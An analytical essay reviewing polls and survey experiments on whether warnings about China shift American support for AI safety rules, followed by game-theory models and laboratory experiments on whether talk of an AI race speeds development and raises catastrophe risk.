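Politicians who reject AI rules because of China still have to win elections, so it matters whether voters accept the argument. Polls find that most Americans want their country to lead in AI and also want strict rules for it. When they have to choose between the two, more choose the rules. Survey experiments, which give randomly assigned groups different messages and compare their answers, could show whether warnings about China change those opinions, but researchers have run very few.

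### How much Americans want to lead

*Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (RAND, 2025) describes a survey in which 2,000 Americans rated the importance of US leadership in AI from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). About 72% gave it at least a 6, and 37% gave it a 10. The answers were almost the same when RAND asked how concerned people would be if China became the leader. RAND concluded that the public seems to agree with the White House that winning should be a top national priority. But people answering these questions didn't have to rank AI against other priorities or say what they would give up for the lead.

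Americans look much less keen than in RAND's survey in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. In Pew's survey, 43% called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead in developing AI. Most of the difference comes from how the two organisations count lukewarm answers. Adding the 34% who told Pew that leading was "somewhat" important brings the total to 77%. RAND's total falls to 56% if we count only scores of 8 or more.

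Pew also found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought leading was extremely or very important. So did 56% of people aged 65 and over, more than twice the share of those under 30.

According to RAND, people more familiar with AI cared more about the US leading in AI but were no more worried about China leading. RAND infers that the worry comes from people's general view of China rather than their knowledge of AI. If so, detailed warnings about Chinese models may add little to voters' existing worry.

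### Questions that make people choose

Change Research, a polling firm that works mostly for Democratic and progressive clients, surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if that meant potentially ceding America's lead to China. Republicans were less supportive of regulation than other voters, but more of them supported it than opposed it, even when the question mentioned China.

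In the firm's March 2025 survey, a majority had already preferred stricter rules, even if those rules made American companies less competitive. A majority also wanted America to keep its lead and slow China's AI development. A company claiming public support for racing and a campaigner claiming public support for regulation could therefore both quote the survey accurately.

The choice that Change Research offered in April is also easier than it looks, because the question mentioned only a potential loss of the lead. Someone who doubted that rules would slow American companies much could choose the rules and still expect to keep the lead. Many Americans also don't think the United States is ahead. In Pew's survey two months later, 36% said China was more advanced in AI, 12% said the United States was, 18% thought the two were level, and a third weren't sure.

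TIME reported on a June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution. In it, 50% of voters wanted America to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and aggressive testing, while 23% wanted America to build such AI as fast as possible to outpace China. The wording made the first option more attractive because it would stop China too, so voters could choose it without accepting any risk of losing.

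Other polls don't make people choose between safety and beating China. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, describes a poll in which AI safeguards and copyright protection were more popular than the view that America must lead China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign, which represents musicians, actors and writers, commissioned the poll and would benefit from stronger copyright protection. A person can support all of these things, so their relative popularity doesn't show which one people would give up.

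For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) asked almost 6,200 Americans whether they agreed with public figures' statements, without naming the speakers. In one, David Sacks called for helping American companies win, removing red tape and building the most AI infrastructure. The statement mentioned no drawbacks, and 35% agreed with it while 21% disagreed. More people, 44%, agreed with Senator Josh Hawley's statement that AI works "against the working man". Toscano and Stone wrote for the Institute for Family Studies, which has warned against preempting state AI laws.

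| Survey | What people had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | Importance of US leadership, from 0 to 10 | 72% gave 6 or more |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Importance of US leadership, in words | 43% extremely or very important, 34% somewhat |
| Toscano and Stone, published January 2026 | Helping American companies win and cutting red tape | 35% agreed, 21% disagreed |
| TIME, June 2024 | Stopping every country from building powerful AI, or outpacing China | 50% to 23% for stopping |
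| Swartz, March 2025 | Stricter rules, even if American companies become less competitive | Majority for the rules |
| Swartz, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if America may cede its lead to China | Majority for the rules |

The polls that seem to show support for the race don't mention its drawbacks, and no poll in the table found a majority for giving up safety rules to stay ahead. A pollster could probably get closer to a majority by describing a worse consequence of falling behind. For example, supporters of safety rules would find "Should America require six months of safety tests if China's armed forces would then have more powerful AI than ours?" much harder to answer than a question about possibly losing the lead. That wording would be unfair unless the pollster also explained what the tests might prevent.

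### Safety against innovation in seven countries

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Each person compared nine pairs of policy proposals, three each on AI at work, in policing and in war, and chose one from each pair. The researchers randomly varied whether a proposal would strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology companies would write the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally. This let them calculate how much each feature affected people's choices.

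People chose proposals for safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals for innovation, roughly 56% to 44%. These averages include the roughly 43% of pairs in which both proposals had the same aim, so the aim couldn't affect the choice. In the remaining pairs, people must have chosen safety about 60% of the time and innovation about 40%.

Americans' preference for safety was among the strongest in the seven countries. Chinese respondents also leaned towards safety, but not to a statistically significant degree. Respondents in the other five countries preferred international regulation, while the Chinese preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that such views reflect a country's competitive position. If they are right, rivalry may make people less willing to share control without making them care less about safety.

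None of the proposals mentioned China or an American lead, and someone can care little about innovation but worry a lot about losing to a rival. A future study could add a fourth feature, the size of America's lead after five years, and vary it from a year ahead to a year behind. Researchers could then estimate how much of a lead Americans would give up for a given safety rule, which a yes-or-no question can't measure.

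### An experiment with messages about an arms race

The early benchmark for testing the race frame itself is an experiment by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, published by the Center for the Governance of AI (2019). All 2,000 American participants first read that, according to leading analysts, the United States and China were starting an AI arms race. A quarter of them read nothing more. The others each read one of three messages:

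- The first reported calls for much more government investment in AI to stay ahead of China, in partnership with American technology companies. It quoted a leaked memo by a national security official that described a Chinese "21st Century Manhattan Project".
- The second warned that both countries might rush to use military AI that they didn't understand or couldn't control. It quoted Elon Musk on the danger of a third world war.
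- The third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who feared for civilisation but thought AI could also do good for the whole world.

All participants then rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The first was that America should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that America should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some of its advantages.

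| Message | Agreed with more military investment | Average score for investment | Agreed with cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 0.61 | 49% |
| Stay ahead of China | 48% | 0.54 | 46% |
| Dangers of an arms race | 46% | 0.45 | 50% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 0.60 | 51% |

The call to stay ahead of China had no detectable effect on either statement. Zhang and Dafoe report that the message about the dangers of an arms race reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, but the share of people who agreed fell by only about three percentage points. The 27% matches the relative fall in the average score, from 0.614 to 0.446, if people who answered "don't know" are counted as average.

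A percentage fall means little when a scale's zero point is arbitrary. If the same answers ran from 1 to 5, the average would drop from 3.61 to 3.45, or less than 5%. The message did shift some opinions, since strong agreement fell from 23% to 18% and disagreement rose from 14% to 20%. But the Center for the Governance of AI says in its own summary only that the message "slightly decreases support". Zhang and Dafoe also tested three messages on two statements. Six independent tests at the usual 5% level have about a one in four chance of producing at least one significant result even if no message works.

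The experiment is weaker evidence against the race frame's influence than it first appears. Even participants who read no further message had just read that an arms race was beginning, so Zhang and Dafoe tested whether more urging changes minds once people have heard of the race. To test the race frame itself, they would have needed a group that read nothing about China. Reading one short text is also very different from hearing years of speeches and advertisements. Few Americans had used a chatbot at the time of the survey.

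About half the participants agreed with the statement on military investment, and about half with the one on cooperation with China, although each statement mentioned a downside. Answers to the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so most people didn't treat investing and cooperating as alternatives. Adding "even if" to a statement therefore doesn't necessarily make people weigh one goal against the other. Zhang and Dafoe suggested that better messages would explain how military investment makes cooperation with China less likely.

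### A reminder of the contest in China

The race frame had a clearer effect in Lee, Larsen and Wu's (2025) experiment on Chinese internet users, *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China*. They reminded randomly chosen participants of either the AI competition with America or American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. These reminders made people more willing to share personal data with private companies and more likely to see data as a key to Chinese companies' success in AI.

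The effect was stronger among men and people with a university education, which Lee and colleagues interpret as a sign of nationalism. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, since men and graduates may also know more about technology or trust companies more. People who said they would share data might also not do so in practice, and a reminder of American sanctions may have made some want to sound patriotic.

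Still, the result suggests how the race frame could benefit companies without any change in the law, since companies get more data to train on if customers give up privacy because they think it helps their country. The two studies don't establish that Chinese people are more easily moved than Americans, because Lee and colleagues asked about a personal choice and Zhang and Dafoe asked about government policy. American sanctions had also visibly harmed well-known Chinese companies, whereas Americans in 2018 had seen no comparable harm from Chinese AI.

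### From voters to officials

Surveys of voters are weak evidence of how officials who decide on chip exports or safety tests think. Officials read intelligence reports, depend on colleagues and donors, and may worry more about being blamed for an American defeat than voters do about the defeat itself. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did. In Pew's survey, half of university graduates thought American leadership was very or extremely important, compared with 39% of non-graduates. Officials may lean the same way, but most people in these groups have never worked in government.

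However, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer found in 2022 that elites and the public usually respond similarly to experiments. If that holds for AI, a short message about China might not move officials much either. Officials would then differ from voters mainly in how often they hear the argument and from whom.

Researchers have run at least one experiment on legislators and AI. In *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff describe working with a think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails told a story about AI, some offered expert information and others only described the think tank. Legislators engaged with the stories as much as with the expert information, according to the researchers' summary for LSE, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024). The experiment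 didn't measure whether legislators changed their position on a bill, and it didn't cover Congress or the White House. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a warning about China makes federal officials less willing to support a safety rule.

*How new issues become polarized* includes an ordinary survey about AI policy, answered by 129 state legislators in 44 states. They make up fewer than 2% of all state legislators, and those who answer a survey on AI are probably unusually interested in the subject.

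Research on other subjects suggests that a lobbyist may need to persuade only a few legislators. Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* describes a study by the political scientist Christian Fong, which found that when a legislator joins a new committee mid-term, their usual co-sponsors begin to vote with them more often on that committee's subject. If Congress works the same way on AI, persuading the few members who specialise in it could win many more votes.

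Public opinion may also influence policymakers on only some aspects of AI. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) distinguishes economic, geopolitical and ethical ways of presenting AI. The public influenced what policymakers paid attention to only when it discussed the economic side. Voters who worry about safety may therefore have less influence than one would expect from the polls.

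If the race frame barely moves voters but still changes policy, it must work mainly through officials, donors and advisers. Alexandr Wang's newspaper advertisement, which Transformer notes began "Dear President Trump", fits this explanation, as does Sacks's phone call before Trump postponed the order on testing new models. But most Americans already want the US to lead in AI, so a politician who talks about beating China may be responding to voters' existing wishes, even if no new message would strengthen them. Voters may also prefer strict rules without caring enough to base their vote on the issue, which would leave politicians free to listen to others.

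Toscano and Stone tried to measure whether voters care enough about AI policy to change their vote. They told each participant a hypothetical candidate's party and one of the candidate's positions on AI, both chosen at random, and asked whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Candidates of both parties gained support by favoring legal liability for AI companies that harm children. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about candidates who wanted to limit state AI laws, but Republican-leaning voters in Louisiana and Michigan strongly disliked such candidates. Toscano and Stone acknowledge that people often say they would change their vote and then don't. The candidates also gave no reasons for their positions, so the experiment can't show whether those voters would have been more favorable if a candidate had said that limiting state laws was necessary to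 beat China.

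## Formal models and laboratory games on whether race talk speeds up development

Race talk could speed up AI development just by convincing each competitor that the others won't slow down, even if it doesn't affect laws, share prices or public opinion. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made an early version of this argument in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), warning that talk of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing, partly because it can help to start one. If Washington believes that Beijing is racing, it has a reason to race too. Beijing then sees the US hurrying and draws the same conclusion, so the belief becomes true even if it was false at first.

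*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines for AI, draws on their paper and argues that even an imagined race makes safety precautions and cooperation between research groups less likely.

Game theory, which works out what players would do given what each stands to gain, can show when race talk could speed up development. Laboratory games, in which people play for small sums of money, can test whether people behave as the theory predicts.

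### When talk can start a race

Suppose two countries each decide whether to race or hold back. The numbers are how good each outcome is for one country, and they are the same for its rival.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You restrain | 4 | 0 |
| You race | 3 | 2 |

Both countries would like mutual restraint best, but a country that holds back gets nothing if its rival races. If *p* is the chance that the rival races, restraint is worth 4(1 − *p*) on average, and racing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 3 − *p*. Racing is better once *p* exceeds one third.

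If you think there is a 20% chance that your rival will race, restraint is worth 3.2 on average and racing 2.8, so you hold back. If alarming speeches then persuade you that the chance is 50%, restraint is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so you race. Your rival sees that you will probably race and races too. You each end up with 2, when you could each have had 4 by holding back. Game theorists call this an assurance game because each side would hold back if it were sure the other would too.

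Talk can also make losing seem worse. If you come to believe that restraining alone is worth −6, because the winner would dominate you, the threshold for racing falls from one third to one ninth. If you think there is a 20% chance that your rival will race, you would now race too, whereas before you would have restrained with the same estimate.

If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, with the other numbers as in the table, racing has an expected value of 5 − 3*p* and restraint 4 − 4*p*. Racing is then better whatever a country believes the other will do, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Race talk changes nothing because both countries would have raced anyway, and reassuring them wouldn't help either. They would need an enforceable agreement to hold back.

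Talk can also have the opposite effect. If the payoff of 5 stays the same but a race between both countries is so dangerous that it is worth −1 to each, a country should race only if it thinks its rival probably won't. A country might therefore boast about racing in the hope that its rival will give up.

The AI researcher Katja Grace argued in *TIME* in 2023 that AI is less like an arms race than like a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Anyone who sprints may drown everybody, including themselves, so it can make sense to walk even if others might run. Her analogy is close to the first game, where a player who races alone does worse than under mutual restraint. Whether she is right depends on how dangerous haste is and how much winning is worth, and economists who have modelled AI races get different answers.

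### How hostility reduces safety

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published one of the first formal models of an AI race, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates and extends. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus the winner's safety level. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, or how much a team minds losing to the others.

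When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. If it chose more safety than that, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If *e* falls to 0.5, the chance falls to 60%, and at 0.2 the leader can be completely safe. Talk that presents the other side as an enemy could therefore make this race more dangerous even if everyone already knew about the race.

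The leading team's average advantage also shrinks as more teams compete. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range, the best of two teams leads the other by a third of that range on average, while the best of five leads the second by a sixth. Armstrong and his colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about one another. Each team in their model decides only once, so none can respond when a competitor slows down.

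### When firms slow down by themselves

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their development speed at any time, from zero (a pause) to one (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed between zero and one. A disaster can happen only when the leading firm's capabilities exceed what safety research can handle, and it would end both firms' profits for good. Until a disaster happens, a firm earns more as its own capabilities grow and less as its rival's do.

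The outcome depends mainly on the hazard, the rate at which a race would bring disaster. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and *g* the speed of safety research. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, situations in which neither firm would gain by changing its behaviour alone. Lasting joint restraint is an equilibrium only if the hazard is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). Constant racing is an equilibrium only if the hazard is no more than (1 − *g*)*α*. In one of their examples *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, so the two limits are 0.5 and 1:

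| Hazard | What the firms can settle into | Whether talk could tip them |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing | No, because they race anyway |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Either racing or pacing | Yes, because each does what it expects of the other |
| Above 1 | Pacing, while constant racing breaks down | Hardly, because even a firm facing a determined racer gains by slowing for a while |

Fudenberg and Koh don't model talk, so the last column is an inference from their results. The middle row is the assurance game again: both firms would earn more if both paced, but neither can bring that about alone. At a hazard of 0.9, a firm with a small lead earns about 1.5% less if it slows down while its rival races than if it races from the start. That loss is small enough that a modest change in what managers expect or care about could reverse their decision.

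The middle range is (1 − *g*)*β* wide, so it exists only because a rival's progress hurts. Nobody has measured the hazard for real AI labs, so we can't tell which row they are in.

Pacing in this model also requires the leader to wait while the other firm races to catch up. Only then do both advance at the speed of safety research. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China. If so, Washington would have to let China catch up first, which American politicians would dislike. Even Amodei, who wants to slow down, wants to keep China behind.

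Secrecy makes pacing harder. Labs use new models internally before they release them, so a firm could speed up unnoticed and have a lasting lead by the time its rival reacted. In the middle range, pacing survives only if the rival can react soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in outside evaluators that could track a lab's progress before release, such as METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Armstrong and his colleagues had found that information made a race more dangerous. The results differ because firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can use what they learn to punish a rival that speeds up.

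In the model, safety research advances at the same speed whatever firms do, so they cannot increase safety by spending more. The firms also care only about their own lost profits. If they cared about the harm to everyone else, restraint would be easier to sustain.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) examines a similar question for countries that either pause completely or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. It argues that self-interest alone could lead them to a moratorium on superintelligence. A country that is sure it would win has more reason to race than one that doesn't know who would win. Telling Americans that they are comfortably ahead could therefore encourage a race as much as telling them China is about to overtake them.

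### Why three labs might take 18 months instead of 69

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period of fastest AI progress, which starts when AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three equal labs have computing power that doubles every six months. Each uses half of it to improve its models, 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. The labs complete the period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint expected profits, they would take 69 months, and the probability would be 6%.

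The labs go too fast for two reasons. First, a lab that speeds up adds to a danger that threatens all three, but it counts only its own third of the possible loss. Second, arriving early improves its chance of becoming the commercial leader, from 33% when all three are level to 55% when it is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals.

Gan combines these reasons in one formula. A racing lab accepts another month's delay only if the delay reduces the accumulated danger by at least

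*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits, *κ* measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds, and *π* is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner as a prize. With three labs, *r* at 0.25%, *κ* at 7.5% and *π* at one half, the minimum is about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule it is only *r*, because no lab can gain on the others. A racing lab therefore demands 33 times as much safety from each month of delay.

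The 18 months are an assumption. Gan took them and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then chose *κ* so that the three labs would race at exactly this speed. The model contributes the comparison with 69 months. That pace is an almost complete stop, with 0.06% of computing power going to research. If the rule could delay progress by at most a year, the period would last 30 months and the probability of catastrophe would be 47%.

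The results also depend on how dangerous AI is. If racing carried a 25% probability of catastrophe, a common rule would reduce it to about 4%, and the commercial prize would explain less than half of the difference on average. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are only 5% to 10%, though not for such a fast scenario. If the probability under racing is below about 12%, no value of *κ* makes the labs race at the assumed speed.

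Gan doesn't study talk either, but talk could affect the model's results through *κ*, which sets how much first place counts. If first place counted half as much, the labs would put 8% of their computing power into research, take 29 months and face a 49% probability of catastrophe. If it counted twice as much, they would put 95% into research, the maximum, and the probability of catastrophe would be 81%. Executives who came to believe that the winner takes everything would presumably act as if *κ* had risen, whatever its true value.

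Reassurance alone would not work on these labs, because if they all slowed to the common pace, each would gain by speeding up again. Their situation is closer to the prisoner's dilemma than to the assurance game. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House Accord, which leaves each lab free to choose its speed. If the Accord led every lab to raise its safety share to 25%, the labs would also put more into research, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%.

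The model doesn't include China. Its labs race each other for customers, and would do so without any foreign competitor. If the model is roughly right, most of the pressure to race would remain even if everyone were persuaded that China isn't racing.

### Fewer labs or slower labs

In Gan's model, two labs put 11% of their computing power into research and take about 28 months. With three labs the share is 50%, and with four it reaches the maximum of 95%. Each new lab adds a rival to beat and reduces how much of the danger each lab counts as its own.

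Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn studied the same question in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026). They assume a fixed pool of resources for the whole industry and find, in Gan's summary, that dividing those resources among more developers shifts them towards speed. Gan instead gives each new lab its own computing power. Both approaches point the same way, which is somewhat reassuring, but both also assume a reward for being first, without which labs would have much less reason to race.

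In the main version of the model, Gan assumes that a new lab adds no danger as long as all labs keep the same speed. If each lab instead adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

In these models, a merger between two of three leading labs would slow the race and breaking one up would speed it up, so antitrust policy conflicts with efforts to slow development. Lina Khan argues that competition makes American AI more innovative. If she is right, that is a reason to oppose competition for anyone who thinks progress is too fast. The models also don't support companies that cite China to defend their size, because in Gan's model the industry moves more slowly when it has fewer firms.

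In Gan's calculation, a single lab would be safest because it would bear the whole danger itself and have no rivals to beat. But the calculation leaves out the prices a monopolist would charge, its political power, and the harm a catastrophe would do to people outside the industry. It also leaves out foreign labs, which would remain after an American merger.

A binding common rule would remove most of the conflict, because in the main version of Gan's model the best common speed is the same for any number of labs. Labs could then stay separate and compete on price and service. However, competitors who agree on how fast to develop their products may be breaking antitrust law. Gan suggests treating standards for safety and pacing differently from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

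In the model, complete openness would also slow all labs to the common pace, because none could get ahead if every lab published its findings immediately. In practice, labs publish late and keep many findings secret, and what they do publish also reaches their foreign rivals.

### What the models assume about people

None of these models includes anyone who lies, lobbies or misunderstands a rival. Each treats a lab or a country as one player with fixed aims, although the disputes over Trump's order on testing new AI models show that a single government can be divided. In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share and keeps it for the whole period. Nobody has estimated the most important quantities, such as the value of a month's lead, from the behaviour of real labs. The models therefore show only that race talk could speed up development under certain conditions, and they are not evidence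 that it has done so.

Experiments can at least test whether people behave as the models assume. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. The game builds on the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which safe developers pay an extra cost and progress more slowly.

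In each round, both participants chose between safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. The unsafe choice paid more in that round, whatever the other participant did. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, but could lose everything they had earned in the game. The chance of losing it rose with the share of their choices that were unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

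Fernández Domingos and Han analysed 2,888 choices by 338 participants, who chose the unsafe option about 58% of the time. The data supported none of the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. Participants who faced a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those who faced 60%, and people who had chosen riskier gambles in an earlier task were no more likely to develop unsafely. The group with a 10% maximum, which the researchers added later, took more risks than the other two.

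The best-known results come from analyses that the researchers had not planned. Among participants who had just played safe, the odds of choosing the unsafe option were about 80% higher after a rival's unsafe choice. That would raise an even chance to about 65%. In simpler versions of the analysis, the odds more than double. But in a version that allows for some pairs being riskier overall than others, the odds rise by only about a third, and the increase narrowly misses statistical significance. That version may understate the effect, because copying is one way for a whole pair to become riskier.

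The evidence that falling behind encourages risk is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both participants had just played safe, the one who was behind was more likely to choose unsafe development next. This result is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out participants' first choices (*p* = 0.113). Among participants who had just made an unsafe choice, those who were behind were no more likely to make another.

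If the copying is real, it supports part of Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument, because one side's haste made the other hurry. But the participants had seen what their rival did, whereas people who hear race talk are expected to believe something they can't see. The game also put only the person who took the risk in danger. An AI catastrophe would harm careful labs too, so real labs may have more reason to restrain each other than the participants had.

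The experiment can't show whether talk of a race matters, because all participants read the same instructions, which described a race for "technological supremacy". To test the effect of that language, researchers would have to give half the pairs a neutral description of the same game.

In a prisoner's dilemma experiment, Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross (2004) found that about twice as many people cooperated when the game was called the "Community Game" as when it was called the "Wall Street Game". Tore Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) found a similar effect, but it disappeared when one player moved first and the other could see the choice. The name therefore seems to change what people expect of each other more than what they want, as the argument about race talk requires. However, the participants were playing strangers for small sums. Governments and labs have spies, analysts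 and years of experience with their rivals, so a label should influence them less.

### Language models as players

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 17% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for the human participants. Models with similar averages could also react quite differently to their opponents, so the results don't show how AI systems in general would behave in a race.

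Pham and colleagues also ran games with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, which is not the steady rise we might expect from Gan's model. But the payoffs and instructions changed along with the number of players, so this is a poor test of whether labs race harder when there are more of them.

This experiment varied the wording, which the experiment with people did not. The researchers gave the small open model Qwen2.5-7B eight different stories about the same game. It never chose unsafe development when the story was about technology, but did so up to a third of the time with other stories. However, the model could barely follow the game. It updated the players' positions correctly in only 12.5% of test questions and worked out the final result in 17%. The stories also affected its choices only when the letter P stood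 for the safe option, not when Q did. The differences are therefore better evidence of the model's difficulty with the game than of the stories' influence.

In another test, the researchers varied their description of the executive of the model's company from cautious to bold about taking risks. The boldest description raised unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points over the most cautious one, depending on the model. They also described executives who believed in mutual restraint or who saw the race as zero-sum, which comes closer to race talk. But a model that follows an instruction about its character is not much like a manager who hears a speech about China and has to decide whether to believe it. Neither this study nor the one with people tested talk of a US-China race.

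### Whether one side should hold back alone

The usual objection to slowing down is that a rival will press ahead. Fudenberg and Koh attribute versions of it to Marc Andreessen, Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Tyler Cowen. American restraint could also increase the danger to everyone if the rival builds the same technology with fewer precautions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, rejects the common argument that democracies must build superintelligence before authoritarian states do.

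The argument against slowing down because of China can be correct, but it depends on the numbers. Suppose that the leader's AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, that its rival's has a 30% chance, and that the rival has a 10% chance of finishing first. The total risk is 21%. If slowing down cut the leader's figure to 10%, the total would fall unless the rival's chance of finishing first rose above 55%. For someone who thought a safe victory by the rival half as bad as a catastrophe, slowing down would be worthwhile only if that chance stayed below about 26%. These figures are invented, but anyone who rejects a slowdown because of China is implicitly making estimates like these.

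The objection is also stronger against long pauses than short ones. A lab with a six-month lead can use two of those months for safety work and still be ahead, provided its rival doesn't speed up. Some precautions don't reduce the lead. Protecting model weights from theft, for example, makes a lab's AI safer and also slows its rival.

It is also uncertain which rival is less careful. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes role-playing games in which people act as governments and AI companies. Players representing the Chinese government tended to prioritize AI that stays under control, and took safety at least as seriously as those representing the United States. Players representing companies were usually the most reckless. These games show only how participants imagine China would behave. But the objection rests on an assumption about Chinese conduct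 too, and its supporters should also have to give evidence for it.

In Gan's model, restraint by one lab lowers the probability of catastrophe, but much less than a common rule does. If one of three labs slows to the common pace, the other two cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Most of this drop comes from having one fewer dangerous project, since the probability would fall to about 61% even if the other two labs didn't react. However, Gan assumes that all three labs are equally careful, so the model leaves out the differences in care that worry opponents of a slowdown.

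Racing isn't a safe alternative to restraint either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that the United States might lose a race it helped start, that a race could lead to war, and that humanity could lose control of the resulting AI whoever won. Its authors, who include Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, point out that AI is harder to count than missiles or planes, so each side could misjudge the other's strength. They want the United States to improve AI safety both on its own and with China.

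The organisers of the role-playing games became more worried about war as they watched people play. They often saw careful safety work wasted near the end of a game because a country about to lose the race started a conflict to stop the winner from locking in its values.
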